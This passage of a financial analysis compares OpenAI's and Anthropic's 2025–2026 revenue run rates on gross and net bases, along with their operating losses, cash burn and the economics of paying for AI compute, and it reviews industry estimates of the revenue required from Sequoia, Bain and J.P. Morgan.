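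OpenAI has nevertheless told its investors and employees that the method inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars, Reuters reported in June 2026. That amount is about right if OpenAI meant the run rate, but far too high if it meant 2025 revenue. At 2025's fee rate, partners would take about $3.6 billion a year from Anthropic's May run rate of $47 billion. Whether "inflates" is fair depends on whether Anthropic or its partner is the principal in the sale. Anthropic responds that it follows established accounting standards.

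Relying on cloud companies to sell Claude carries risks for Anthropic however the sales are counted. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of it, up from 42% a year earlier. A dispute or delay could leave Anthropic short of cash even where it has its own contract with the customer. Long reports that the cloud companies can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which could influence how much compute they allocate to it and how hard they promote Claude. In return, Anthropic gets access to their sales teams and existing customers, and it thinks any one company would find it hard to build that reach alone.

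### OpenAI's $70 billion and $50 billion

Investors wanted to directly compare the run rates reported in August 2026, which were $40 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic. In September, Axios and other outlets reported a run rate of about $70 billion for OpenAI.

Mills later traced this figure to information that investors had received. It was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue by adding the partners' share of sales, as Anthropic does. Bao Yilong (鲍奕龙), in *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差*, a Chinese summary of the press coverage, attributes the calculation to OpenAI's investors, while the Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) attributes the earlier figure to OpenAI itself.

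On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors its run rate was approaching $50 billion at the end of September, and CNBC confirmed the figure. Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, reports that an unnamed source said the new figure was net and the earlier one gross. Wheatley gives the gross figure as $68 billion.

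The Nasdaq index lost 1.25% that day, its worst daily loss since mid-August, and the broader S&P 500 lost 0.5%. Oracle, which has large contracts to supply OpenAI with compute, fell 5.5%, CoreWeave 8% and Nvidia 2.9%. Both indexes had opened lower before the report appeared, so it probably caused only part of the fall.

The correction did not mean that customers were spending less on OpenAI's models. For investors, $70 billion was the better measure of total demand for those models because it included everything customers paid. But OpenAI pays Oracle and its other suppliers out of the money it keeps, so investors who had taken the $70 billion as OpenAI's own income had good reason to reconsider whether it could afford its contracts.

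Some of the worry about slowing growth, however, may have come from comparing a gross figure with a net one. Bao reports that OpenAI's new documents put its run rate at the end of July at about $30 billion, rather than the $40 billion reported earlier. The earlier figure was about a third higher than the new one, and September's gross figure was about 40% higher than the net one, which suggests that the $40 billion may also have included the partners' share. If so, an investor who compared it with October's $50 billion would have seen 25% growth in two months, when net run rate had grown by about two-thirds.

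OpenAI's other growth figures support the lower starting point. The company told investors that its run rate had grown 77% during the third quarter, and that its run rate from business customers had grown 107%. Growth of 77% over the quarter gives a run rate of $28 billion at the end of June 2026, which is consistent with $30 billion a month later. Bao describes the 77% as growth over a year, but that would put the run rate at about $28 billion in September 2025, well above the $21.4 billion reported for the end of that December.

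The lower figures also remove more than half of the $4 billion gap between OpenAI's 2026 revenue forecast of $35 billion and the revenue that its reported run rates implied. With run rates of $28 billion at the end of June and $30 billion at the end of July, revenue for the year comes to about $36.5 billion.

### A like-for-like range

The table uses these figures to make a rough comparison of the two developers on both a gross and a net basis. It estimates Anthropic's net run rate by subtracting 6–10% from its run rate, and assumes that the $40 billion reported for OpenAI in the summer was gross.

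| Run rate | End of July 2026 | End of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, gross | above $65 billion | about $71 billion |
| OpenAI, gross | about $40 billion (assumed gross) | $68–70 billion |
| Anthropic, net (estimated) | $59–61 billion | $64–67 billion |
| OpenAI, net | about $30 billion | just under $50 billion |

At the end of September, Anthropic was clearly ahead on a net basis, by about $14–17 billion. Its gross lead of about $1–3 billion is too small to be sure of, because its $71 billion figure is an estimate. OpenAI had narrowed the gap considerably since July on both measures.

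Headlines usually compare Anthropic's gross figure with OpenAI's net one. This gives Anthropic a lead of $21 billion, which is larger than its lead when both figures are gross or both are net. Axios tried to correct for this in August by reducing Anthropic's $65 billion to a net figure and subtracting OpenAI's $40 billion, which gave a lead of roughly $19–21 billion. If the $40 billion was gross, Axios compared Anthropic's net figure with OpenAI's gross one, and the true net lead was nearer $30 billion.

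The gross and net leads differ so much because OpenAI keeps much less of each partner sale. If it receives 20 cents per dollar and counting gross adds $20 billion to its run rate, partner sales would be about $25 billion a year, of which OpenAI keeps $5 billion. Those sales would then make up a tenth of its net run rate but more than a third of its gross one.

Public data do not allow an exact comparison. OpenAI has not published its total sales through partners, and the 20 cents is an outside estimate of a share that can vary between partners. OpenAI also reports only certain partner sales net, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the $50 billion needs adjusting. Dong reports that investors who tried to convert the figures concluded that they lacked the information to do so accurately.

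The estimate for Anthropic is firmer, but its 16-cent average covers only Amazon and Google in 2025. New contracts, or more sales through Microsoft, could have changed the average in 2026. With 48% of revenue coming through cloud providers, a 6–10% reduction in total revenue means the providers keep about 12 to 21 cents of each dollar sold through them.

Even an exact comparison of net revenue would not show which company has more money left for research and future compute. If Microsoft pays to run the OpenAI models it sells, OpenAI can spend most of its 20 cents on other things, whereas a developer that keeps 84 cents may have to pay for inference out of it.

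## How do the developers' losses compare with their income?

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's operating loss was $1.35 for every dollar of revenue, while Anthropic's was about 3 cents. In 2025, both companies lost more than $1.50 per dollar of revenue. Anthropic came close to breaking even within nine months, but OpenAI's total loss kept growing.

Some of the figures in this comparison are more reliable than others. Anthropic's 2026 results come from its prospectus. Its 2024 and 2025 results come mostly from a draft that Reuters saw, which Dina (2026) summarises in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. OpenAI has not published accounts, so its annual figures come from audited documents that the technology writer Ed Zitron obtained and reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). The Financial Times independently verified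 them, according to *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026). OpenAI's 2026 figures come from press reports, based partly on what it told investors.

Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars. A dash means no figure is available. The cash column gives free cash flow, which is cash from the business minus capital spending, so a negative figure is cash burn.

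| Company and period | Recognised revenue | Operating result | Net result | Cash flow | Operating loss per $1 of revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 3.70 | −8.78 | −8.84 | – | $2.37 | Leaked audited accounts |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.07 | −20.92 | −60.35 | – | $1.60 | Leaked audited accounts |
| OpenAI, Q1 2026 | 5.7 | −9.3 | – | – | $1.63 | Press |
| OpenAI, Q2 2026 | 6.7 | −12.3 | – | – | $1.84 | Press |
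| OpenAI, Q3 2026 | 10.0 | −13.5 | – | – | $1.35 | Press |
| OpenAI, 2026 (forecast) | 35 | – | – | −45 | – | Press |
| OpenAI, 2027 (forecast) | 105 | – | – | −40 | – | Press |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 0.39 | −2.98 | – | – | $7.72 | Filing and draft filing |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.59 | −8.06 | −42 | – | $1.76 | Draft filing |
| Anthropic, Q1 2026 | 4.73 | −1.67 (derived) | – | – | $0.35 | Filing |
| Anthropic, Q2 2026 | 11.56 | +0.97 | – | – | none (profit) | Filing |
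| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 16.29 | −0.69 | −80.7 | +3.45 | $0.04 | Filing |
| Anthropic, Q3 2026 | 16.96 | −0.57 | −23.3 | – | $0.03 | Filing |

OpenAI's loss per dollar of revenue looks larger partly because it counts some partner sales net of the partner's share. In September, its run rate was 40% higher on a gross basis. If the same was true of revenue throughout the quarter, gross revenue would have been about $14 billion and the loss about 96 cents per dollar. Anthropic's loss under net reporting would still be less than 4 cents per dollar, so the accounting difference explains only a small part of the gap.

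OpenAI's loss grew in the third quarter even though its costs fell relative to its revenue. Revenue rose by $3.3 billion, while operating costs rose by about $4.5 billion, from $19.0 billion to $23.5 billion. Each extra dollar of revenue therefore came with about $1.36 of extra cost, which lowered the average from the second quarter's $2.84. The loss will shrink only if costs rise by less than revenue. Anthropic achieved this in the second quarter, when revenue rose by $6.8 billion and costs by $4.2 billion, but not in the third, when revenue rose by $5.4 billion and costs by $6.9 billion.

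Outsiders cannot make the same calculation for Google or Meta. Google uses its models in search, advertising and cloud services, and it is unclear from outside how much of those businesses' revenue comes from the models. Its chips also serve several businesses, so any division of their cost would be arbitrary. Meta is similarly hard to assess because it earns most of its money from advertising. SpaceX both develops models and rents out chips. Its agreements with Anthropic could cover up to $84.5 billion of capacity through 2029, Dina reports, so part of its AI income may be rent from a competitor.

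### Reconciling OpenAI's reported losses

Four different figures for OpenAI's 2025 loss have appeared in the press: $9 billion, $20.9 billion, $38.5 billion and $60.4 billion.

The lowest figure, $9 billion, was a forecast. Fortune (2025) reported in November that OpenAI expected to spend about $22 billion against $13 billion of sales. The sales forecast was accurate, but the audited accounts show $34 billion of costs. The spending forecast may have been closer to a measure of cash, which would leave out pay in shares and the $3.64 billion that OpenAI still owed Microsoft at the end of the year. But Fortune called the $9 billion a net loss, and as a net loss it was far too low.

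The $20.92 billion figure is the operating loss, and it is the best of the four for judging whether revenue from customers covers the cost of the business. The net loss of $60.35 billion also includes a $41.55 billion charge because financial instruments that investors held had risen in value. Smaller items, such as interest, offset about $2 billion.

The $38.53 billion is the part of the net loss that belongs to the owners of OpenAI's parent company. In the accounts, the other $21.8 billion belongs to investors with stakes elsewhere in the group. This step only divides the loss among different owners, though Zitron describes it as removing costs.

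His headline comparison, that losses rose nearly eightfold, uses the parent's share of the loss in both years. OpenAI's operating loss rose 2.4-fold, from $8.78 billion to $20.92 billion in 2025, while revenue rose 3.5-fold, so it lost less per dollar of revenue than the year before.

Reports of OpenAI's 2026 losses conflict mainly because some leave out pay in shares. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) gives operating losses of $10.1 billion for the second quarter and $10.9 billion for the third. The third-quarter figure is adjusted (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion*, 2026) and leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Jinrongjie (金融界, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*, 2026). Adding that back gives $13.5 billion, the same as the Financial Times figure in *OpenAI expects $45bn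 cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026).

The earlier quarters fit the same pattern. *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (Zhang Beibei, 张贝贝, 2026) gives larger losses for both. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites The Information for a first-quarter operating margin of about −122%, which comes to a loss of about $7 billion.

| OpenAI, 2026 ($ billion) | Revenue | Smaller reported loss | Larger reported loss | Difference |
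|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 5.7 | about 7.0 | 9.3 | about 2.3 |
| Second quarter | 6.7 | 10.1 | 12.3 | 2.2 |
| Third quarter | 10.0 | 10.9 | 13.5 | 2.6 |

The differences for the first two quarters are about the size expected if they were also share-based pay, though neither Zhang nor Augment says they are. By the larger figures, OpenAI lost about $35.1 billion from operations in nine months, on revenue of $22.4 billion. Its third-quarter loss alone was greater than all of Anthropic's operating losses since it was founded, according to the Financial Times.

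### What OpenAI spends the money on

OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, made up of $19.18 billion for research and development, $7.5 billion for the direct cost of providing its services, $5.73 billion for sales and marketing, and $1.57 billion for administration. About half of the total, $17.2 billion, went to Microsoft. That included $10.59 billion under research and development, which Zitron thinks was most likely the cost of training models.

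OpenAI would have had an operating loss of about $1.7 billion in 2025 even if its research and development had cost nothing, so investment in future models explains only part of its losses. Its gross profit, which subtracts only direct costs from revenue, was $5.57 billion, slightly less than it spent on sales and marketing.

In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI again spent more on sales, marketing and administration than it made in gross profit. Zhang reports gross profit of $2.2 billion and research and development costs of $8.6 billion. With an operating loss of $9.3 billion, that leaves about $2.9 billion for sales, marketing and administration. Gross margin had fallen from 42% in 2025 to 39%. No such breakdown is available for the third quarter, when revenue grew much faster, so gross profit may since have begun to exceed sales, marketing and administration costs.

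Anthropic would be profitable without its research spending. Its operating loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $1.26 billion, and more than half of its $34.5 billion of expenses went on compute and infrastructure, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). If even a tenth of that compute and infrastructure spending went to research, cutting it would have turned the loss into a profit.

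### How a rising valuation creates a loss

Anthropic had an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025. Its operating expenses were $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure. Its net loss was larger, at $42 billion, because it also included a rise of about $34 billion in the estimated value of earlier financing that could turn into Anthropic shares.

It may seem odd for a company to lose money because investors think it is worth more. Consider a company with 100 million shares worth $10 each:

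1. It borrows $100 million from an investor, who receives a convertible note. The investor can exchange the note for 10 million shares.
2. The company receives $100 million in cash and records a debt of $100 million.
3. A year later, new investors pay $40 a share. The 10 million shares that the noteholder could claim are now worth $400 million, so the note is worth about $400 million as well.
4. The company carries the note at its current value. It raises the recorded debt to $400 million and reports the $300 million increase as a loss.
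5. The investor converts the note. The company issues 10 million shares and removes the $400 million debt, without paying any cash.

The loss reflects a cost to the older shareholders, who have given up shares now worth $400 million in return for $100 million. But the company has as much money for chips as before the share price rose. If the price then fell to $25 before the investor converted, the company would report a gain of $150 million, so bad news about its business could improve its net result.

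An investor in a loss-making developer can record a gain. Cape Fear Advisors points to Amazon, which recorded a $12.3 billion increase in one quarter, mainly from its preferred stock in Anthropic.

The same kind of charge explains nearly all of Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Most of that loss was not cash spending. Anthropic had raised $141 billion, and Mowshowitz counts $131 billion still on hand in October. He describes the notes as already converted in practice. Once they formally become shares, increases in their value will no longer add to Anthropic's losses.

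### Anthropic's operating loss and its 15% margin

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, its only profitable quarter of the last seven. In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $567 million, though its adjusted operating margin was 15%.

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the adjusted margin excludes share-based pay and the charges for matching employees' charitable donations, which came to $2.0 billion and used no cash. An adjusted margin of 15% on $16.96 billion of revenue is about $2.5 billion, so share-based pay and any smaller items must have been about $1.1 billion.

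| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | −0.57 |
| Donation-matching charges, added back | +2.0 |
| Pay in shares and any smaller items, added back (derived) | about +1.1 |
| Adjusted operating profit | about 2.5 |

The adjusted figure is more useful for judging whether Anthropic can pay its cloud bills, since neither excluded cost uses cash. It is less useful to someone buying the shares, because employees expect to be paid in shares every year and Anthropic would probably have to offer them more cash if it stopped. Counting pay in shares as a cost but still excluding the donation charges gives a profit of about $1.4 billion, or a margin of about 8%.

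OpenAI's adjusted margin for the same quarter was −109%. Share-based pay was about 26% of revenue at OpenAI, compared with 6–7% at Anthropic, so leaving it out raises OpenAI's margin more.

The adjusted result still includes the cost that Anthropic mainly blamed for its loss, $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments. According to the filing, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), this compute "currently costs significantly more" than similar compute under Anthropic's multi-year contracts. If long-term prices were at least 12% lower, paying them would have removed the operating loss. Anthropic expects to replace the expensive capacity as its long-term contracts begin, which should lower the price it pays for each chip.

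The extra compute clearly affected what Anthropic calls compute efficiency, the revenue it collects for each dollar of infrastructure cost. According to Tully, this was less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The third quarter's compute bill of nearly $10 billion implies a figure of about $1.70. That is still much better than a year earlier, but the ratio had begun to fall after two quarters of rapid improvement.

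Anthropic moved from an adjusted operating loss to a profit between the first and second quarters of 2026. It made $1.62 billion of adjusted operating profit in the first half of the year, and its 19% margin in the second quarter comes to about $2.2 billion, so it must have had an adjusted loss of about $0.6 billion in the first quarter. Two profitable quarters are a short record, and profit grew only slightly in the later one.

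### Cash tells a different story from profit

Anthropic's business brought in cash in the first half of 2026 despite an operating loss of $0.69 billion. Share-based pay and other excluded charges, when added back, account for about $2.3 billion of the difference. Another $2.3 billion came from elsewhere, probably including customers' advance payments, unpaid bills and interest on Anthropic's large cash reserves. Capital spending then took less than $0.5 billion, leaving free cash flow of about $3.45 billion.

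Renting nearly all its chips helped Anthropic by keeping its capital spending low. Tully reports that it now plans to buy the chips for some data centres. A company that buys a chip pays for it at the start but spreads the cost over several years in its profit figures. Anthropic could therefore report rising operating profits and still use up cash.

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. Dina cites The Information for both burn figures. OpenAI had just over $50 billion of assets at the end of 2025, almost half of it in cash, so it could not have covered that burn without new funding.

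The expected cash burn for 2026 is also larger than the adjusted losses. Those losses total about $28 billion for the first nine months. If the fourth quarter resembles the third, they will reach about $39 billion for the year, $6 billion less than the expected burn. The difference could be capital spending or advance payments for compute, neither of which counts as a cost straight away.

In its 2027 forecast, OpenAI expects revenue to triple from $35 billion to $105 billion. If customers pay at about the time the company records the revenue, its total cash spending would rise from $80 billion to $145 billion. Spending would therefore grow by 93 cents for each extra dollar of revenue, so cash burn would fall slightly. Because spending on compute is largely fixed in advance, that fall depends almost entirely on sales.

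OpenAI's longer-term forecasts have also changed. In documents given to investors in summer 2025, it projected an operating loss of about $74 billion in 2028 alone and meaningful profits by 2030. According to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026), in May 2026 it expected negative free cash flow of about $305 billion from 2026 to 2030, and in July it cut this to $278 billion. If the July total assumed the lower cash burn for 2026, this year's overrun has added about $20 billion and offset most of the reduction.

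Subtracting the latest figures for 2026 and 2027 from the July total leaves $193 billion for 2028 to 2030, or about $64 billion a year. The figures come from different forecasts and may not be fully consistent, but they suggest that OpenAI expected its heaviest cash burn after 2027. They also exclude much of the cost of its expansion, which partners are financing.

### How every model can make money while the company loses it

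Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that annual accounts can make a developer look less healthy than it is. Each year's revenue comes mostly from a model the company developed earlier, while that year's costs include developing a more expensive successor. The company could therefore report a loss even if every model earned back its cost.

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model that earns $2 billion the next year, after the cost of running it for customers. In that second year the developer spends $5 billion on the successor. If each later model also costs five times as much as the last and earns twice its cost, the accounts look like this:

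| Year | Earned by the previous model | Spent on the next model | Company's result | Profit the new model will eventually make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | $1 billion | −$1 billion | $1 billion |
| 2 | $2 billion | $5 billion | −$3 billion | $5 billion |
| 3 | $10 billion | $25 billion | −$15 billion | $25 billion |

The company's losses keep growing although every model doubles its money. To see why, let r be what a model earns for each dollar of development cost, and let k be the factor by which the cost rises from one model to the next. For each dollar that the previous model cost:

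model's profit = r − 1

company's result in the year that the model is on sale = r − k.

Each model pays for itself if r is greater than 1, but the developer makes a profit only if r is greater than k. Here r is 2 and k is 5, so the developer loses money. If it only doubled its spending in the fourth year, to $50 billion, it would break even, because the third model would earn $50 billion. If it then held spending at $50 billion, it would make a profit of $50 billion in the fifth year.

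This arithmetic is sound, and it explains why a developer can lose money even when its models are good investments. But a loss alone does not show whether they are. With r at 2 and k at 5, the company loses $1.50 for every dollar its models earn. It would lose the same $1.50 with r at 0.8 and k at 2, even though no model would recover its cost. The two companies would differ in growth, since the first's earnings would grow fivefold each year and the second's would only double.

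The argument also depends heavily on the newest model, which is always the largest investment and the only one without a sales record. If the third model in the example earned $10 billion instead of $50 billion, the three models together would have cost $31 billion and earned $22 billion. The $6 billion profit from the first two would not cover the third's $15 billion loss.

### Have real models earned back their cost?

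A rough test compares a year's research and development spending with the next year's gross profit. OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024 and made $5.57 billion of gross profit in 2025, so r, the ratio of gross profit to the previous year's spending, was about 0.7. For 2026, its forecast revenue of $35 billion and the first quarter's gross margin of 39% give a gross profit of about $13.7 billion. That is again about 0.7 of the $19.18 billion it spent on research and development in 2025.

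On this test, OpenAI's models have not earned back their cost within a year, even before the company pays for marketing and administration. The one-year lag is an approximation, since OpenAI releases some models in the year it develops them and some of its research helps later models. A model could also still be earning money in its second year. Even so, the first condition in Amodei's argument, that r exceeds 1, appears not to hold for OpenAI.

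Anthropic does much better. Its total operating expenses in 2025, including the cost of serving customers, were $12.65 billion. It took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears*, puts Anthropic's margin before training costs at 80%, which would leave about $26.6 billion. Even a 50% margin would leave $16.6 billion, more than its total operating expenses in 2025.

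Anthropic has also come close to meeting the second condition. Its compute and infrastructure spending in the third quarter was nearly five times what it was a year earlier, yet its income almost covered all its costs. If research spending grew about as fast as the total, its recent models must have earned several times what they cost to develop. But that result came from a year of exceptional growth, and a model that costs five times as much will need similar growth to do as well.

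### Research that belongs to no single model

Whether a model pays for itself depends on what counts as its cost. OpenAI's gross profit of $5.57 billion in 2025 was about 11 times the $500 million that Epoch AI estimated for its final training runs in 2024, but nearly 30% less than its spending on all research and development.

Counting only the final training run as a model's cost leaves out the experiments that made the model possible, while counting every experiment that year includes work on models that will appear later or never. The company has to pay for failed experiments too, so over several years the revenue from its models must cover the cost of all its experiments. A claim that each model is profitable means little unless the person making it says how much research spending is included.

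### Short lives and falling prices

In the example, the first model earned $2 billion over a full year. If a better model replaced it after six months, it would earn $1 billion and only break even. If it were replaced after four months, it would earn about $670 million and lose a third of its cost.

Models do lose their appeal this quickly. Mowshowitz connects Anthropic's slower third quarter with the lukewarm reception of three successive versions of its Opus model and with Astra, a strong competing model from OpenAI. When customers switch to another model, the developer of the old one has less time to recover its cost, and it also loses their revenue if the new model is a competitor's rather than its own.

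Price cuts can reduce earnings by a much larger percentage than they reduce revenue. If the example's model brought in $3 billion and cost $1 billion to run, a 30% price cut with no change in usage would lower revenue to $2.1 billion. Running costs would stay the same, so earnings would fall by 45%, from $2 billion to $1.1 billion. To make up the difference, the developer would need much more usage or lower running costs.

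OpenAI cut the prices of two models in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% and GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, Zhang reports. At Anthropic, lower prices on new model versions and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. That is slightly more than Anthropic's operating loss for the third quarter. But Anthropic would not necessarily have broken even at the old prices, because customers might have used Claude less.

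### Free users

Most of OpenAI's users pay nothing, so paying customers or investors have to cover the cost of their requests. A calculation that includes only paying customers would make a model look more profitable than it is. But some free users later subscribe or bring ChatGPT into their workplace, so part of the cost is a form of marketing.

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By August, Landymore reports, its advertising run rate was about $1 billion a year, or around $1 for each of its roughly one billion users. Advertising would have to grow many times over to make much difference to OpenAI's operating losses, which exceed $10 billion a quarter. Anthropic has less of this problem because it sells mainly to businesses.

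### Can a developer stop training?

Amodei argues that developers will make profits once the cost of each new model stops rising so fast. A developer could in principle stop training and sell the model it has. In the example, a developer that stopped after the third year would earn $50 billion and have no successor to pay for.

In practice those earnings would soon shrink, because customers can switch to a better model and many have no long-term contract. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets its AI systems to improve their own successors. A company in that position must keep investing in research to hold on to its present customers, so some of its spending on the next model belongs with its running costs.

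Slower growth in training costs would help a developer much more if its rivals slowed down too. Existing models would then sell for longer and successors would cost less, which would raise r and lower k. For OpenAI to be profitable by 2030, as it forecasts, either spending across the industry must grow more slowly or its sales must grow faster than the cost of staying competitive.

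## How much revenue would pay for the compute?

For a developer, paying for compute can mean covering this year's compute bill from this year's sales, meeting every payment it has committed to over the coming years, or earning enough for whoever bought the chips to make a profit on them. Published estimates of the revenue the AI industry needs range from $650 billion a year to $6 trillion, partly because they use different definitions of paying for compute.

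Contracts that are already signed require less revenue growth than the headline totals suggest. Anthropic could meet its commitments to the end of 2030 if its revenue grew about 1.4× a year. OpenAI would need growth of about 1.8× a year to reach its 2030 target, but even then it would have spent more on compute by 2030 than it had taken in.

### Formulas for the required revenue

For a single year, the calculation is

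required revenue = yearly compute cost ÷ share of revenue left for compute after other costs.

Suppose a developer spends $40 billion a year on compute, and staff, marketing and other costs take 45% of its revenue. That leaves 55% of revenue for compute, so the developer needs about $73 billion a year to break even.

Anthropic's accounts are a rough guide to the share of revenue that can go to compute. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, or 48% of revenue. In the third quarter it spent about 59%. Other costs took 43–44% of revenue in both quarters, so Anthropic could have spent about 56% on compute without an operating loss. Excluding share-based pay and the donation charges, that limit was about 67% in the second quarter and 74% in the third.

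A commitment that runs for several years needs a formula for the whole period. The developer can pay if

(share left for compute × total revenue) + cash reserves + new funding ≥ total payments due.

If sales start at a pace of R dollars a year and grow steadily by a factor of g each year, total revenue over T years is R × (g^T − 1) / ln g. This extends the earlier formula for next year's revenue to T years. A developer whose total revenue covers its total compute costs can still run short early on, because suppliers will not wait until 2030 for payments due in 2027.

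Investors want their money back with a return on top. Let r be the yearly return they require, n the number of years the equipment lasts, and m the share of revenue left for the equipment's owners after running costs. Then

required yearly revenue = investment × a ÷ m, where a = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n).

The factor a is the fixed yearly payment, like that on a mortgage, that repays one dollar plus the investors' return over n years. If chips last five years and investors want 10% a year, a is 0.264. A cloud company that buys $100 billion of chips then needs $26.4 billion a year from them after running costs. If running costs take half of its revenue, it needs $52.8 billion of revenue a year. It would need $40 billion a year to recover the $100 billion with no return.

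### Estimates for the whole industry

David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital made the best-known early estimate. In September 2023 he calculated that AI needed $200 billion of revenue, and in 2024 he raised this to $600 billion. TechSpot sets out his steps:

1. Forecasts put Nvidia's data-centre sales at a run rate of $150 billion by the end of 2024.
2. Chips make up about half the cost of an AI data centre, with energy the main other cost, so he doubled the figure to $300 billion.
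3. The companies that use the chips need a gross margin of 50%, so he doubled it again to $600 billion.

Cahn allowed nothing for the cloud companies' own profit, so the full requirement would be higher. But his $600 billion, often quoted as a yearly need, is the revenue that one year's chips must earn over their whole lives. If chips last four years, those bought at the 2024 pace would have to earn $150 billion a year, and the previous year's chips another $50 billion. The yearly need would reach $600 billion only after Nvidia had sold chips at that pace for four years, though it has since sold far more.

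The consulting firm Bain (2025) projected that the world's computing demand could reach 200 gigawatts by 2030, and that building enough data centres would take about $500 billion of investment a year. From the ratios of capital spending to revenue that cloud companies can sustain, it concluded that this investment would need $2 trillion of yearly revenue. Bain estimated that the money available would fall $800 billion short even if companies moved all their on-premises computing to the cloud and also put into data centres everything AI saved them in sales, marketing, customer support and research, which it took to be about 20% of those budgets.

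Bain tripled its estimate a year later. Quinn (2026) presents the new report in *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI's $6 Trillion Buildout*, and Cooter (2026) explains the calculation in *$6T in annual AI revenue needed to pay off data center investments*. The largest cloud companies' capital spending could reach $780 billion in 2026, five times its level three years earlier, and yearly spending on AI infrastructure could reach $1.5 trillion by 2031. If capital spending is 25% of revenue, the industry needs $6 trillion in revenue that year. Bain expects today's consumer and business markets for AI to be worth at most $1.8 trillion by then. The other $4.2 trillion would have to come from newer markets, including AI in search, self-driving vehicles and drones, robotics, and new products such as medicines.

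Bain assumed four dollars of revenue for each dollar of investment both times, so the increase in required revenue came entirely from higher forecasts of spending. Its estimate of available revenue rose by only half, from $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion, and the shortfall grew fivefold.

In January 2026 J.P. Morgan Asset Management gave a much lower estimate, citing the bank's research from the previous November. It said a 10% return on current AI investments would require revenue of $650 billion a year, equivalent to $35 a month from every iPhone user, which its strategist Stephanie Aliaga called feasible but "a high bar". By June the bank expected $5.5 trillion of AI capital spending, according to *What bubble?* (Estrada, 2026), and still thought the boom could continue because the big cloud companies were profitable.

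| Estimate | Spending to be paid for | Method | Required revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cahn, 2024 | Nvidia sales of $150 billion a year | Doubled for other data-centre costs, then doubled for margin | $600 billion over the chips' lives |
| Bain, 2025 | $500 billion a year | Capital spending at 25% of revenue | $2 trillion a year by 2030 |
| JPMorgan, 2025 | A buildout of roughly $5 trillion | 10% return | $650 billion a year |
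| Bain, 2026 | $1.5 trillion a year by 2031 | Capital spending at 25% of revenue | $6 trillion a year |

### Chip lifetime, margins and the required return

Bain's and JPMorgan's estimates of the revenue needed differ by far more than their spending forecasts. A $5 trillion buildout spread over five years would cost $1 trillion a year. At Bain's ratio of revenue to spending, that would require $4 trillion of yearly revenue, six times JPMorgan's figure.

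JPMorgan's $650 billion is 13% of $5 trillion. By the formula for returns, 13% a year gives investors their 10% if the equipment lasts about 15 years and its owners keep every dollar of revenue. JPMorgan may have calculated the figure differently, but $650 billion a year can return 10% on $5 trillion only if the equipment is long-lived, running costs are very low, or both.

The table applies the formula to $5 trillion under different assumptions.

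| Equipment lasts | Required return | Owners keep | Yearly revenue required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 10% | 100% of revenue | $0.66 trillion |
| 15 years | 10% | 50% | $1.3 trillion |
| 5 years | 10% | 50% | $2.6 trillion |
| 3 years | 10% | 50% | $4.0 trillion |
| 5 years | 0% | 50% | $2.0 trillion |
| 5 years | 20% | 50% | $3.3 trillion |

The revenue required depends most on how long the equipment lasts and what share of revenue the owners keep. Either cutting the equipment's life from 15 years to five or halving the owners' share doubles the revenue required. Raising the return from zero to 10% adds about a third.

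Anthropic's chip leases run for about five years, while some of its power deals run for 20, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. This suggests that a data centre's buildings and power connections last for decades, while its chips need replacing several times. Because chips are such a large part of the cost, 15 years would be a generous estimate of the average lifetime of the whole data centre.

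The table also counts the full $5 trillion as in use at once, although the earliest chips would wear out while builders were still installing the last ones. JPMorgan asks whether a single buildout can earn a return, while Bain asks how much revenue would let the industry keep spending at the same rate indefinitely. Bain's standard is tougher and probably more relevant for developers that have to keep up with rivals.

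Economists at Goldman Sachs were more optimistic that such revenue could exist. Fortune (2025) quotes their estimate that AI's productivity gains in the United States would earn capital owners $8 trillion in present value, with a plausible range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion. The central estimate is well above the $5.5 trillion that JPMorgan now expects companies to spend, and the low end is slightly below it. But capital owners include every company that uses AI. A bank that cuts its costs with Claude may keep most of the benefit and pay Anthropic little, especially if competition keeps pushing down token prices.

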